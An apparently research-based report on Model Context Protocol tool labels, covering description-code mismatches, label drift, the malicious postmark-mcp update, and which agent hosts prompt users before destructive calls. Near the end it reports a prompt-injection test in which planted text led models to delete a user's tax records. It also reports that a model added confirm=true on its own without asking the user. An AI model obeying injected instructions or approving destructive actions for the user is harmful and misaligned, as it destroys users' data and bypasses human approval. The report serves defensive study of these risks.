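Still, 3.1% seems low. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, AI coders examined every tool in 40 repositories and classed 319 of the 1,519 (21%) as destructive. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because this audit covered published source code instead of remote servers and counted tools that send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands, which a builder could in good faith label as non-destructive. But differences in definition seem unlikely to explain a sevenfold gap. The same study estimates that 70% of destructive tools (95% interval 43% to 88%) have neither a destructive label nor any confirmation step on the server, so it seems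 likely that most carry no warning from their builders.

### How DCIChecker compares a description with the code

Finding out whether a label is wrong requires comparing it with the tool's behaviour. The largest study to do this tool by tool, *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), looks at prose descriptions. It introduces DCIChecker, a program that reads a tool's description and code and decides whether they match.

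DCIChecker begins by collecting the server's code, which it never runs. A Python server can register a function as a tool in several ways, and DCIChecker recognises four of them. For each tool, it extracts the name, the input schema, the description and the function that runs first. That function is often only a few lines long and calls others to do the work, so DCIChecker follows the calls through the project's own code to a depth of three. It also lists sensitive operations, such as network requests and reads of secret settings, with their arguments where it can determine them.

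A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares this bundle of code with the description. Language models tend to go along with the way a question is put, so DCIChecker asks in one prompt whether the description is consistent with the code and in another whether it is inconsistent. Each answer includes a verdict, the kind of inconsistency, if any, and the reasons. If the answers differ, even just on the kind of inconsistency, a further prompt gives the model both sets of reasons and asks for a decision. Otherwise, DCIChecker accepts them.

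The researchers checked 400 tools by hand and used them to compare three versions of the program. Precision is the share of flagged tools that were inconsistent, and recall is the share of inconsistent tools that the program flagged.

| Version | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Only "is it consistent?" | 95.9% | 47.2% |
| Only "is it inconsistent?" | 78.8% | 100% |
| Both, with arbitration | 96.0% | 97.5% |

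The model missed more than half of the errors when asked only to confirm a description. When asked only to find fault, it caught all of them but raised many false alarms. The two answers differed for 153 of the 400 tools, so arbitration decided more than a third of the cases.

DCIChecker's definition of an inconsistency has two parts. Let F stand for what a tool does and E for its effects on the environment. A tool is inconsistent if

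F(description) ≠ F(code), or E(code) ⊈ E(description)

DCIChecker counts a description as wrong if it lists features the code lacks or omits features the code has. For effects, it counts only omissions, so a description that warns of a deletion that never happens passes. Like most of the privacy-label studies, DCIChecker isn't designed to find excessive warnings about effects.

The researchers divide the errors into seven kinds. The table applies them to a tool described as "search local notes". The last column gives a false hint that might look right to someone who had read only that description.

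| Kind of error | Example | Hint that could be false |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | The code also searches a cloud account | `openWorldHint: false` |
| Overclaimed function | The description also mentions cloud notes, but the code searches only local ones | None |
| Misclaimed function | The code deletes the note it finds | `readOnlyHint: true` |
| Ambiguous function | The description is only "process notes" | None in particular |
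| Undeclared resource use | The code first builds an index of the whole disk | None |
| Undeclared change of state | The code changes who may open the notes folder | `readOnlyHint: true` |
| Undeclared data leak | The code uploads each query | `openWorldHint: false` |

### One description in ten

Shi, Zhang and colleagues ran DCIChecker on 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers and found 1,907 of them (9.9%) inconsistent. Another 2,170 tools had no description to check. Among the 17,030 tools with descriptions, the rate was 11.2%. The researchers suspect that some descriptions are missing by accident. MCP's Python toolkit can take a tool's description from the comment at the top of its function, and a builder who doesn't know this may never write that comment.

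Of the servers, 775 (35%) had at least one inconsistent tool, but the 183 servers (8%) with three or more account for 60% of all cases. Where a server had several inconsistent tools, about two-thirds showed that server's most common kind of inconsistency. The errors probably cluster this way because one builder writes all of a server's descriptions with the same habits and templates, much as one builder labels all of a server's tools or none of them. A host that catches one false description on a server should expect more there, and should probably distrust the server's hints too.

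Most of the errors wouldn't endanger anybody's files. The most common kind, at 35.4%, is overclaiming, where the description includes features that the code lacks. Undeclared side effects make up 24.8% of the cases, or about 473 tools, which is 2.5% of all the tools in the study. About one description in ten was wrong in some way, and about 2.8% were wrong mainly because they left out a side effect.

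The real number of tools with undeclared side effects is probably higher than 473, because DCIChecker assigned each case to one main kind. A tool that both overclaims and makes undeclared changes may be counted only as overclaiming. But the 473 also include tools whose only undeclared side effect is heavy disk or processor use, which none of the four hints covers.

The recall of 97.5% also needs correcting before it is applied to the whole collection. The researchers checked 400 tools by hand, 200 that DCIChecker had called inconsistent and 200 that it had called consistent. It was wrong about eight in the first group and five in the second. DCIChecker called 15,123 tools consistent in total, so at the second group's error rate of 2.5% it would have missed about 380 inconsistent ones. With some 1,830 correct detections, that puts recall for the full set near 83%, though anything from about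 68% to 94% is plausible because the estimate rests on only five misses. The corrected total is about 2,200 inconsistent tools, or 13% of those with descriptions.

DCIChecker does best on the kinds of error that matter most for permissions. The researchers also planted 280 false descriptions, 40 of each kind. DCIChecker caught all 40 data leaks and 39 of the 40 state changes. It did worst on vague descriptions, catching 26 of 40. Planted errors may be easier to spot than natural ones, though.

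In *Don't believe everything you read*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) used a different measure on 10,240 servers from several MCP marketplaces. They used a language model to extract the features of each server's code and public documentation, then measured how much of the code the documentation covered. Coverage was below 80% for 1,393 servers (13.6%). Severe mismatches were largely absent among the most popular projects.

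That is well below the 35% of servers in the other study, but the thresholds explain much of the difference. DCIChecker's figure includes any server with even one bad description among 20 good ones, and such a server could easily pass the 80% mark. Li and colleagues also disregarded documented features that are missing from the code, the most common error in the DCIChecker study. Their method probably misses many inconsistencies too, since it found only 90 of 197 real ones when Shi, Zhang and colleagues rebuilt and tested it.

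A more basic problem with using documentation as the yardstick is that a host and its model work from the tool list instead. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the documentation for a stockbroker's server leaves out its functions for submitting and cancelling orders. This would surprise somebody who installed the server after reading the front page, but `submit_order` may have an accurate description in the tool list. In another example, the documentation presented a server as read-only, but its code included a function that changes a user's information. That is closer to a false-safe label.

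### A wrong description isn't always a wrong hint

DCIChecker treats a tool's name, input schema and prose as its description. It doesn't check the hints, so its 9.9% figure isn't an error rate for capability labels. A tool can have an accurate description and wrong hints, or the reverse.

In one real case, a tool's description offered local weather forecasts, but its code fetched exchange rates. `readOnlyHint: true` would still be correct, because both tasks only look something up. Another tool, supposedly a simple echo, returned the user's message with a secret key from the server's settings attached. No existing hint covers this kind of serious leak.

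In other cases, labelling the tool to match its description would have produced a false-safe label. A PDF converter's description presented the conversion as local, but the code uploaded the file to an outside service, so `openWorldHint: false` would have been wrong. A tool that offered to run queries "safely" on a salary database accepted any command and saved the changes, so `readOnlyHint: true` would have been wrong.

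A tool's description can also be accurate while its hint is false. A builder can write "permanently deletes a note" but leave in `readOnlyHint: true` from an earlier copy of the code. DCIChecker would pass this tool. The warning would reach the model, but a host that relies on the hint would skip the approval prompt.

Hints could be more or less accurate than descriptions. A hint has only two values, so it can't be vague or list imaginary features, which rules out the most common error in descriptions. But builders have more reason to keep descriptions accurate. The model chooses tools by their descriptions, so a bad one can mean that the tool gets the wrong requests, and users will complain. A false `readOnlyHint: true` makes the tool run more smoothly, and nobody notices until something goes missing. The 2.8% is therefore only a rough indication that undisclosed effects are a real but minority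 problem, and the false-safe rate for hints could be lower or several times higher.

### What nobody has measured

No published study has checked all four hints against the code for a broad sample of tools. The nearest is *When Neither Side Confirms*, which looked only at destructive tools. It found that roughly one in twenty is labelled safe and has no confirmation step on its server. The share rises to at least one in ten when tools missed by the study's first filter are included. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) found that the hints for 118 of 481 tools differed from their own draft ratings of reversibility, but they say this isn't an error rate, because the ratings may also be wrong.

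Nobody knows what share of the tools marked read-only can write, or what share of those marked closed-domain contact an outside service. Nobody has counted the opposite mistake either, where a harmless tool carries an alarming label. Working out how far to trust a safe label requires the mislabelling rates for both destructive and harmless tools, and combining estimates from different samples gives unreliable results.

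*How are AI agents used?* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort 177,000 MCP tools into perception, reasoning and action, and human reviewers agreed with it 81% of the time. Comparing those categories with `readOnlyHint` could help find false labels, but the method is too inaccurate to measure a small error rate. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 read-only labels are false, and that a sorter is 81% accurate on both true and false labels. It would flag about 40 of the 50 false labels, along with about 180 correct ones. People would have to check all of the flagged tools, and more than four-fifths of them would be correctly labelled.

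DCIChecker's precision shows that a program that reads the code can do much better. An obvious next study would give it the hints instead of the prose, but would first have to define what the hints mean. In *When Neither Side Confirms*, AI models from two companies read the same code and agreed on whether a tool was destructive for only 89% of the tools. Two people who checked a sample disagreed with the AI verdict on five of the 56 tools they were sure about. In all five cases, the AI verdict was "destructive", but the people considered the action, such as renaming a project, reversible or harmless. A measured error rate of 5% is not very informative if a different definition could change it by another five percentage points.

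Better definitions still wouldn't let outsiders fully check the labels on servers whose code is private. In August 2026, 49.7% of the servers in the registry were available only remotely. The number of these servers had grown by 70% in the 39 days before Afsar's second count, compared with 26% for servers that users can only install locally. Some builders of remote servers publish their source, but an outsider can't confirm that the published version is the one that runs. Researchers can call a remote tool from a test account and see what it returns and what changes in the account, but they can't see whether it also keeps a copy of every query.

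## How do labels go out of date?

A label that fits its tool when a user installs it may no longer fit a month later. This is label drift, a mismatch that develops when the tool or its label changes and the other doesn't. Mismatches that exist from the first release aren't drift. Drift can happen because the builder changes the code but not the label, the label changes after the user has approved the tool, or the tool's name starts pointing to a different server.

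### New code under an old label

Suppose a user installs version 1.0 of `search_notes` in March. The label is accurate, and the user tells the host to always allow the tool. The host's settings name the package without a version number, so new releases are picked up automatically. In May the builder publishes version 1.1, which saves recent searches in a file so that users can repeat them. The host starts the new version, requests the tool list and receives the same name, description, parameters and hints as before. But the tool now writes to disk on every search, so `readOnlyHint: true` is arguably false. In July version 1.2 syncs that file between the user's devices through an online service, so `openWorldHint: false` is now wrong too. The builder still thinks of the tool as a search and never looks at the label.

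Nobody in this story is malicious, and each release is a small improvement. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, lists this kind of gradual change as one form of "rug pull", in which a server changes its behaviour after gaining trust. An attacker could make the same small changes on purpose.

A tool's behaviour can also change without a new release. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeID*, sent fixed queries to 59 read-only tools on 16 published servers, then repeated them eleven times over eleven weeks. Seven tools' responses changed, although the servers' version numbers stayed the same. Three of these tools report the weather, so their responses were expected to change. A fourth, which recommends Amazon documentation, gave answers that differed more and more from its original ones, apparently because of the online service behind it. The other three changed when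 the researchers reinstalled their servers at the same version numbers. These servers accept a range of versions of a validation library, and their error messages had a different form after the reinstall. These changes were not evidence of malice and did not necessarily make any label false, but a harmful change could happen in the same way.

### The email tool that began copying every message

The best-documented case of a tool becoming malicious after people had adopted it is `postmark-mcp`, a package that let agents send email through the delivery service Postmark. According to the security company Koi, which discovered the problem, the first 15 versions worked properly, but version 1.0.16 added a line that sent a blind copy of every email to the developer's own server. Postmark gives the same sequence and says the package was an impostor with no connection to the company. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604*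 (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, also dates the change to version 1.0.16.

The scale of the leak is less certain. Koi, which sells a product that catches such malicious updates, describes a tool that became part of people's daily work, with 1,500 downloads a week, and guesses that it leaked 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. But ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the first upload to 15 September 2025 and the malicious version to 17 September, and puts total downloads at about 1,643. If those dates are right, the package was harmless for two days.

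An accurate label for version 1.0.15 would still have been accurate for version 1.0.16, because a tool that sends email isn't read-only and reaches the outside world with or without the blind copy. An approval prompt wouldn't have helped much either, since the server added the extra recipient after the host had sent the call. The four hints are so coarse that a tool with an already alarming label can become much worse without making the label false.

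### Changes after the user has approved the tool

A user's approval of a tool usually stays in force after the tool's definition changes. In *SchemaCaps*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) compared successive releases of 39 public servers (604 releases in all) and found 1,197 cases in which an existing tool's parameters changed. A tool's hints became more alarming in only two cases. Some of the tools may have had no hints to revise, but builders evidently change parameters far more often than labels.

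New parameters can matter as much as new code. In version 0.1.34 of Desktop Commander, a server that runs commands on the user's computer, the tool `execute_command` accepted a command and a time limit. Version 0.1.35 added a parameter for choosing the shell, the program that interprets the command. Every old call still worked, but a rule about which commands are safe in one shell may not hold in another. Of the 580 changes that left old calls working, 412 widened what an agent could send. At least 76 of those added or widened a parameter that controls something consequential, such as where data goes. These changes were concentrated in a few servers, so they can't be used to estimate a rate for MCP as a whole.

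The team surveyed eight clients and scanners and found that six don't prompt for approval again when a tool's parameters widen. It couldn't determine whether the other two do.

A host can also keep using an old label after the builder has corrected it, because Model Context Protocol (2026) lets hosts reuse a cached tool list until its freshness time runs out. Some developers go further and freeze the definitions. Vercel's *Addressing security and quality issues with MCP tools in AI Agent* introduces a program that does this, because names, descriptions and parameters can change without warning even on a trustworthy server. Freezing blocks corrections as well as malicious edits. If the builder of `search_notes` corrected `openWorldHint` to true, a host with a frozen copy of the hints would still treat the tool as closed-domain.

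### How often do servers change what they advertise?

The widest evidence comes from the official MCP registry, which lists each server's name, a short description and the location of its package or remote endpoint (the internet address where it runs). Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, collected the whole registry in August 2026 and compared successive versions of the 8,900 servers that had published more than one. Just over half had changed their description, packages or endpoints. Kraishan calls a change "silent" when the identifiers stay the same but the meaning or destination changes.

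| Change | Servers | Share of the 8,900 with several versions | Share of all 21,643 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any advertised change | 4,547 | 51.1% | 21.0% |
| Silent change | about 3,610 | 40.6% | 16.7% |
| New description | 3,242 | 36.4% | 15.0% |
| Endpoint moved to another host | 370 | 4.2% | 1.7% |

Most of these "silent" changes are less sinister than the term suggests. Any rewritten description counts as a silent change, even if the only edit was to fix a typo. About nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had at least reworded a description.

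The 370 servers that moved their endpoint to a different host machine are the clearest cases of a name that now leads somewhere else. A host application that looks up the name again will send the user's data to the new address, and the protocol doesn't notify anyone. Kraishan thinks most of these moves are routine migrations, but neither the registry nor a client can distinguish a migration from a takeover. Only servers with a remote endpoint can make such a move, and about 36% of the version records list a remote endpoint, so the rate of such moves among remote servers may be closer to 10%.

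Kraishan also found that half of the servers that changed did so for the first time on the day they were published, and concluded that a user's review at installation is typically out of date within a day. That seems too strong, because a second release within hours is often a fix for a botched launch, and most users install later.

None of the 72,606 version records contains a tool definition, because the registry has no field for one. The records lack the tools' hints, parameters and descriptions, and they don't show what the code does. The entries for all three versions of `search_notes` could therefore be identical except for the version number. The census measures how often servers change, but how often those changes make a hint false is still unmeasured.

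### Are servers that change silently less secure?

Kraishan scanned the servers' source code for patterns that suggest security weaknesses. Servers with silent changes had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding (95% interval 2.56 to 3.42). Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. For example, if 8% of the servers without silent changes had such a finding, about 20% of those with silent changes would.

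This doesn't show that silent changes make servers insecure. The scan covers one moment, so a weakness may be older than the change. Kraishan attributes both to a careless development process. Size and age could also explain both, since larger and older projects had more findings in a separate analysis and have probably had more occasion to change. The 2.96 isn't adjusted for either. Remote hosting could also play a part, because remote servers had more findings and only they can move an endpoint.

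A builder wouldn't make the server any safer by no longer rewriting descriptions. The result is also weak evidence about labels, because most of the high-severity findings concern servers that accept network connections without authentication, which doesn't affect whether `readOnlyHint: true` is accurate. Checking for silent changes may still be an easy way to choose which servers to inspect first.

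### Why does another study find so much less change?

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, followed the same registry through 120 snapshots over 89 days, from April to July 2026, and found that 75.2% of servers never changed their entry. The 24.8% that did is lower than Kraishan's 51.1% because Kraishan leaves out the 12,743 servers with only one version. Those servers can't have changed their entries, since the registry's rules don't let anyone edit a version's metadata after publication (Model Context Protocol). Including them lowers Kraishan's rate to 21%, close to Bharti's.

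The agreement is partly luck, because Kraishan's version histories go back up to eleven months, which gives servers more time to change, while Bharti's figure is higher than it would otherwise be because it counts a change to any field. For changes to descriptions alone, *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* quotes Bharti's figure as 8.6% of servers, compared with 15% in Kraishan's census. The longer history probably explains much of that gap.

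Changes also spread across servers more slowly than the daily figures suggest. On a median day, 1.47% of entries changed. If each change affected a random server, about 36% of servers would have changed within 30 days. Bharti measured 11.9%, because the same servers change repeatedly. The 5% of servers that changed most often produced 61% of all changes.

An auditor who rechecked only that busy 5% would miss most of the known servers whose descriptions later change. Bharti ranked servers by their changes in an initial period, and the top 5% included only about 20% of the already known servers whose descriptions changed afterward.

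Past changes predict future ones. A server that had rewritten its description in the first half of the study had a 13.8% chance of doing so in the second half, compared with 2.8% for the others. But few servers had rewritten theirs before. Of 1,000 servers, about 50 would have a past rewrite, and about seven of those would change again, along with about 27 of the other 950. Rechecking only the 50 would therefore catch about seven of 34 changes, or a fifth. Rechecking more servers would help little, because the other 950 have no past rewrites to rank them by.

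The ranking also leaves out servers that join the registry later. They account for roughly half of the servers that change their descriptions, so the top 5% includes only about 10% of all the servers that change theirs. Bharti recommends rechecking a description whenever it differs from the one the auditor judged, which would take about 39 rechecks a day. Bharti also recommends rechecking the whole registry at regular intervals, which would add about 2,700 rechecks a day if done weekly.

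Bharti runs a commercial scanner that judges these descriptions, and its records show that an auditor's verdicts can also go out of date. Of its 18,543 verdicts, 747 (4%) were about text that was no longer published. Half of those were out of date from the start because the scanner had read an old copy of the registry. Even constant rechecking wouldn't reveal a change in a tool's hints or code, because a registry description is just a blurb of at most 100 characters.

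### What can versions, hashes and signatures catch?

Each of these remedies compares a tool with an earlier record of it, so what it can catch depends on what the record covers.

With versioned definitions, the builder publishes the tool's description, parameters and hints under a version number and can't edit them afterwards. The host records the version that the user approved and compares later versions with it. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) proposes such immutable definitions together with cryptographic proof of identity, and Kraishan wants the registry to store them and show what changed. This would expose an edited label but not the new behaviour of `search_notes`, because the tool's definition is the same in all three versions.

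Catching that requires a record of the code, which a hash can provide. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. It can bind a label to exact code as follows:

1. Someone checks version 1.0 of `search_notes` and records its label together with the hash of its package.
2. Before running the tool, the host computes the hash of the package on the user's computer.
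3. If the two hashes match, the recorded label applies. If they don't, the host ignores the label and treats the tool as unlabelled, and therefore as dangerous.

Version 1.1 would fail at the third step, whatever its builder intended. Parts of this already exist. Model Context Protocol's *Package Types* requires a SHA-256 hash for one package format, MCPB. The registry doesn't validate the hash, but clients do before installation. However, the hash only identifies the file and doesn't tie a checked label to it.

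A hash covers only the data it was computed from. If the package downloads a library during installation, the library can change while the package's hash stays the same. This is how the answers changed for three of the tools that Chen and colleagues tested. Identical code can also behave differently after a certain date, or when a service it contacts sends different instructions. If the label was wrong in the first step, the hash binds the wrong label to the code.

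Signing adds a check on the publisher's identity. The publisher signs each release with a secret key, and the host checks the signature against a public key it saved earlier. A stranger who takes over the package's name but not the key can't produce an update the host will accept. But as Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues (2026) write in *Signed, Sealed, Leaked*, a signature proves who published the exact bytes, not what the code does. The developer of `postmark-mcp` could have signed the malicious version 1.0.16 as validly as version 1.0.15. A host that trusted whichever key came with the first version would have accepted the update, while one that required Postmark's own key would have rejected the impostor's package from the start.

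| Change to `search_notes` | Comparing definitions | Hashing the package | Checking the signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| The builder edits the hints | Catches it | Catches it if the hints are in the package | Misses it |
| The builder changes only the code | Misses it | Catches it | Misses it |
| A separately installed library changes | Misses it | Misses it unless the hash covers the library | Misses it |
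| A stranger publishes under the same name | Catches it if the definition differs | Catches it | Catches it if the stranger lacks the key |
| The operator of a remote server changes the code | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

### Asking the user again

When a host detects a change, it can suspend the tool, show the user what is different and wait for new consent. It is difficult to choose which changes to ask the user about. Ameur and colleagues counted how often each of four rules would have triggered a prompt about existing tools over 565 updates.

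| The host asks again when | Questions |
|---|---|
| The description or parameters change | 2,004 |
| The parameters change | 1,197 |
| The parameters may allow something new | 645 |
| Old calls may stop working | 617 |

Under the strictest rule, users get an average of 3.5 questions per update, and more than eight per update for the 15 popular third-party servers in the sample. Many would be about rewording, and users who get that many questions will probably stop reading them. The last two rules produce about the same number of questions, but about different changes. The rule that checks whether old calls still work lets through all 412 widening changes, including the new shell parameter in Desktop Commander. The researchers' own rule, which produced the 645 questions, is designed to catch them.

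Their rule also suspends a tool when its hints become more alarming, but not when they become more reassuring. That makes sense if the user has already permanently approved the tool. It would be a mistake for a host that uses labels to decide when to prompt the user, because a tool labelled destructive last week could avoid all further prompts by changing its label to read-only. Such a host should ask the user about changes in either direction.

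Asking for consent again can't protect against a change that the host doesn't detect. When the researchers changed a tool's behaviour but left its definition alone, the attack succeeded under every rule they tested.

On remote servers, that kind of change needs no new release. The host never receives the code, so it has nothing to hash. It can save the server's address and tool definitions and detect changes to either, but the operator can replace the program behind them at any time. Signing the published source doesn't help, since the server may run different code. Repeated test queries like those of Chen and colleagues reveal only changes that affect a tool's answers.

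The Model Context Protocol's maintainers haven't settled how to treat changes made after approval. Their security group's charter still lists as a topic whether such a change counts as a new version, a reason for re-approval or a security event.

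## What do agent applications do with the labels?

The most detailed evidence on whether hosts act on the labels comes from *When Neither Side Confirms*, which Junwei Yao and four colleagues published in November 2026. They read the source code of servers and hosts to check whether a person has to approve a destructive call when both run on their default settings.

### Does the server ask?

Approval prompts come from the host, but the server can also ask the user questions through elicitation, an MCP feature in which the host shows the user the server's question and returns the answer. Elicitation works only on hosts that support it, and MCP doesn't prescribe what the server should do on other hosts. If `merge_notes` uses elicitation to ask whether to move the original notes to the trash, its builder has to decide in advance whether the merge goes ahead or stops when the host can't relay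 the question.

Some server developers rely on the host application to ask the user for confirmation. A server for the mapping program QGIS, for example, skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves".

The researchers sampled 1,000 code repositories from the official registry, taking the 200 with the most stars and drawing 800 at random from the other eligible ones. A rule-based program searched these for tools and flagged any that looked destructive, for example because the name contained "delete". Two AI models from different companies then read the code of 366 flagged tools. Each model independently assessed whether each tool was destructive, in the study's broad sense that includes sending messages, and what confirmation its server required. A third model resolved the disagreements, which left 269 destructive tools.

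To check 60 of these verdicts, two people judged the tools without first seeing the verdicts. They agreed with the models about the type of confirmation for 58 tools. They took a stricter view of which tools are destructive, which would remove about 12% of the tools counted as destructive.

The flagging program turned out to be a weak filter. In 40 repositories whose tools the researchers listed in full, it had missed 83% of the destructive ones. They added the missed tools to their estimate, with these results:

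| What the server does before a destructive call | Share of destructive tools |
|---|---|
| Nothing, and the tool has no destructive label | 70% |
| Nothing, but the tool has a destructive label | 20% |
| Requires a confirmation that the model can give | 8.9% |
| Asks the user, but goes ahead if the host can't relay the question | 0.2% |
| Refuses unless a person has answered | 0.5% |

An estimated 90% of destructive tools therefore have no confirmation on the server (95% interval 82% to 95%). The split between the first two rows is much less certain, with an interval of 6% to 44% for the second row.

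The safeguard in the third row also offers little protection. A typical tool of this kind runs only if the call includes `confirm=true`, but the model writes the call and can add this itself. When the researchers asked one model to delete a note on such a server, it included `confirm=true` in its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had requested it and without consulting the user. Servers request confirmation from a person for fewer than 1% of destructive tools, so protection depends almost entirely on the host.

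### Does the host ask?

The researchers examined 41 popular open-source hosts: 25 finished applications and 16 agent SDKs, which are kits developers use to build their own agents. An AI coding agent traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in a fresh installation of each host. A second agent from another vendor repeated the work for 20 of the hosts and reached the same result every time.

| Default for an ordinary MCP call | Applications | Agent SDKs |
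|---|---|---|
| The host asks the user | 7 | 0 |
| The host decides from the labels | 1 | 0 |
| An AI classifier decides | 1 | 0 |
| No approval step | 16 | 16 |

32 of the 41 hosts run the call without asking anyone. They include well-known applications such as Cline, Goose, LibreChat and n8n. Twelve of the SDKs offer an approval option or a place to add one, but a developer has to switch it on.

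A destructive label made no difference to the outcome on 39 of the hosts. Some of them ask for approval with or without the label, and the rest have no approval step and ignore it. The two exceptions are Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, which bases its decision on the labels, and Qwen Code, which uses the classifier.

The team also ran some of the hosts against a test server with a `delete_note` tool. When a destructive label was the note's only protection, the coding agent opencode and four SDKs deleted it without showing an approval prompt. Two other coding agents, Codex CLI and Crush, showed a prompt first, and cancelling it prevented the deletion.

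In that test, the user wanted the note deleted. In a second test on the four SDKs, the user asked for one deletion, but the list of notes contained an instruction, planted by the researchers, to delete the user's tax records too. Of five low-cost models, one never followed the instruction, and the other four deleted the tax records in 479 of 960 runs. On the version of the server where a label was the only safeguard, all 180 attempts to delete the tax records succeeded.

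A larger but less detailed study, *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026), had similar results. It covered 1,723 open-source MCP applications with at least ten GitHub stars, and an AI model classified their controls from selected source files. Only 37.2% had a step that blocks a tool call until the user approves it. Lists that let users enable or disable servers or tools in advance were much more common, at 77.2%, but without an approval step, an enabled tool runs without the user confirming each call. A fifth of the applications had neither control. The model's classifications were 96.5% accurate in the 30 applications that the researchers checked by hand.

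Majeed and colleagues' 37.2% counts applications with an approval step anywhere in the code, whether or not it is on by default. The smaller study's similar figure of 32% (8 of 25) counts applications that ask by default or decide from labels. Majeed and colleagues cite the desktop assistant 5ire as an application that asks before each call, but *When Neither Side Confirms* lists it as having no approval step by default. Either the feature is off in a fresh installation or the code changed between the studies. The share of all open-source MCP applications that ask by default is therefore probably below 37%.

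### Codex CLI and VS Code

Codex CLI is the only host in the sample whose treatment of MCP calls depends mainly on the labels. By default, it skips the approval prompt for tools labelled read-only and not destructive, and for tools labelled non-destructive and closed-domain. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, a destructive label always triggers a request for approval, even if the tool is also labelled read-only.

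Daniel Vaughan's *The Writes Mode* (2026) describes a stricter option called `writes`, which OpenAI added in July 2026. This option skips the prompt only for read-only tools. Users also can't approve a tool for the rest of the session, so they have to answer every time.

| The tool's label | Default mode | `writes` mode |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only and not destructive | Runs | Runs |
| Can write, non-destructive, closed-domain | Runs | Asks |
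| Can write, non-destructive, open-world | Asks | Asks |
| Destructive | Asks | Asks |
| No label | Asks | Asks |

(The default column follows the reading of the source code in *When Neither Side Confirms*. Vaughan has unlabelled tools running without a prompt in the `auto` mode, which would be a serious gap, but the reading of the code is more recent.)

If `merge_notes` declared only `destructiveHint: false`, it would still trigger a prompt in either mode, because `openWorldHint` defaults to true. If the builder added `openWorldHint: false`, the tool could move notes to the trash without a prompt in the default mode, but would still trigger one in `writes` mode. Neither mode would catch the version of `search_notes` that sends queries to an outside service under its old read-only label.

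By contrast, the version of VS Code that the researchers traced asks the user to approve MCP calls unless the tool is labelled read-only or the server runs in a sandbox. A builder can therefore avoid the prompt by falsely setting `readOnlyHint: true`, but not by falsely setting `destructiveHint: false`.

This exemption may not last. According to VS Code's *Integrate MCP servers with Copilot*, `readOnlyHint` affects confirmation in the "Local harness", a component that can run an agent inside the editor. Microsoft has deprecated that harness and plans to remove it in February 2027. Users are supposed to move to the Copilot harness, and the guide warns builders not to assume that `readOnlyHint` bypasses approval there, since "Tool annotations describe behavior, not permission grants."

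The Copilot harness relies more on the user's settings. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* lists three levels: manual approval (the default), review by an AI model, and "Allow all", which runs every call without confirmation. Sessions in a worktree, a separate copy of the code, always use "Allow all", so a user can have manual approval in one window and no prompts in another.

### What if every host followed the defaults?

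When each of the 269 destructive tools is paired with each of the 25 host applications, 60.7% of the pairs have no enforced approval. This share mostly reflects the hosts, because 16 of the 25 (64%) have no approval step, and servers ask the user or refuse the call in only about 3% of all pairs.

The share depends heavily on which applications are in the sample. Adding seven closed-source ones, including Claude Code, Claude Desktop and Cursor, lowers it from 60.7% to 47.5%, about what one would expect if those seven let almost nothing destructive run unapproved. The researchers classified these seven from documentation because they couldn't read the code. Both figures count each pair equally, regardless of how many people use it, so 60.7% isn't the chance that a real user's destructive call runs unapproved.

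The researchers then calculated what would happen if every host asked for the user's approval before running a tool, unless the tool was labeled read-only or non-destructive. MCP's defaults imply roughly this rule.

| | Current defaults | Prompt unless labelled safe |
|---|---|---|
| Destructive pairs without approval, 25 applications | 60.7% | 5.4% |
| Destructive pairs without approval, all 41 hosts | 74.9% | 5.4% |
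| Flagged but harmless pairs where the user is asked, 25 applications | 32.5% | 82.6% |
| Flagged but harmless pairs where the user is asked, all 41 hosts | 19.9% | 82.4% |

The 5.4% is the same in both rows because the host's own default no longer matters. The remaining tools are the one in twenty destructive tools mentioned earlier that have a safe label and no confirmation on the server. The rule fixes missing labels but does not correct labels that falsely mark a tool as safe.

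The true remainder is larger than 5.4%, because that figure covers only tools that the program flagged. A destructive label was one reason for flagging a tool, so the program was good at finding honestly labelled tools but could easily miss a destructive tool with a mild name and a safe label. Including the destructive tools that it missed raises the share to at least 10.6% across all 41 hosts. This is a minimum because the program did not detect about half of the missed tools at all, and the calculation assumes that those tools have no labels and would trigger a prompt.

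The same figures suggest that a safe label on a dangerous-looking tool is some evidence of safety, since about 17% of the flagged but harmless tools avoid a prompt under the rule, compared with 5.4% of the destructive ones. But most flagged tools are destructive. If 70% are, which is close to the share in the sample the models coded, then about four in ten of the safe labels on flagged tools are false. The sample wasn't drawn to measure this, so the figure could be well off. Still, a host would be wise to prompt the user about a tool called `delete_records`, whatever its label.

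The rule's drawback is more prompts. The increase from 32.5% to 82.6% covers only harmless tools that looked suspicious enough to flag, and the program usually didn't flag a tool whose name began with "get" or "list". Ordinary lookup tools without labels would also cause prompts, and about half of the tools on a typical registry server lack labels. Accurate read-only labels would remove many of these prompts.

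Server-side changes would work less well. If every host relayed elicitation questions, the unapproved share in applications would fall only to 56.7%, because few destructive tools send any. If nearly every destructive tool instead refused to run without an answer, nothing would run unapproved, but 71% of the pairs would end in a refusal. Some of those refusals would come just after the user had approved the call in the host's own prompt, which the server can't detect.

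### Do people read the prompts?

*When Neither Side Confirms* records whether a prompt appears, not whether anybody reads it. In the 25 applications, a prompt now appears for about 35% of the destructive pairs, and under the rule this would rise to about 94%. The rule would still stop more unwanted calls overall unless the share that users stop, out of those they are asked about, fell below about 37% of its present level (35 divided by 94). If users now stop 80 in 100, for example, that would have to fall below 30 in 100.

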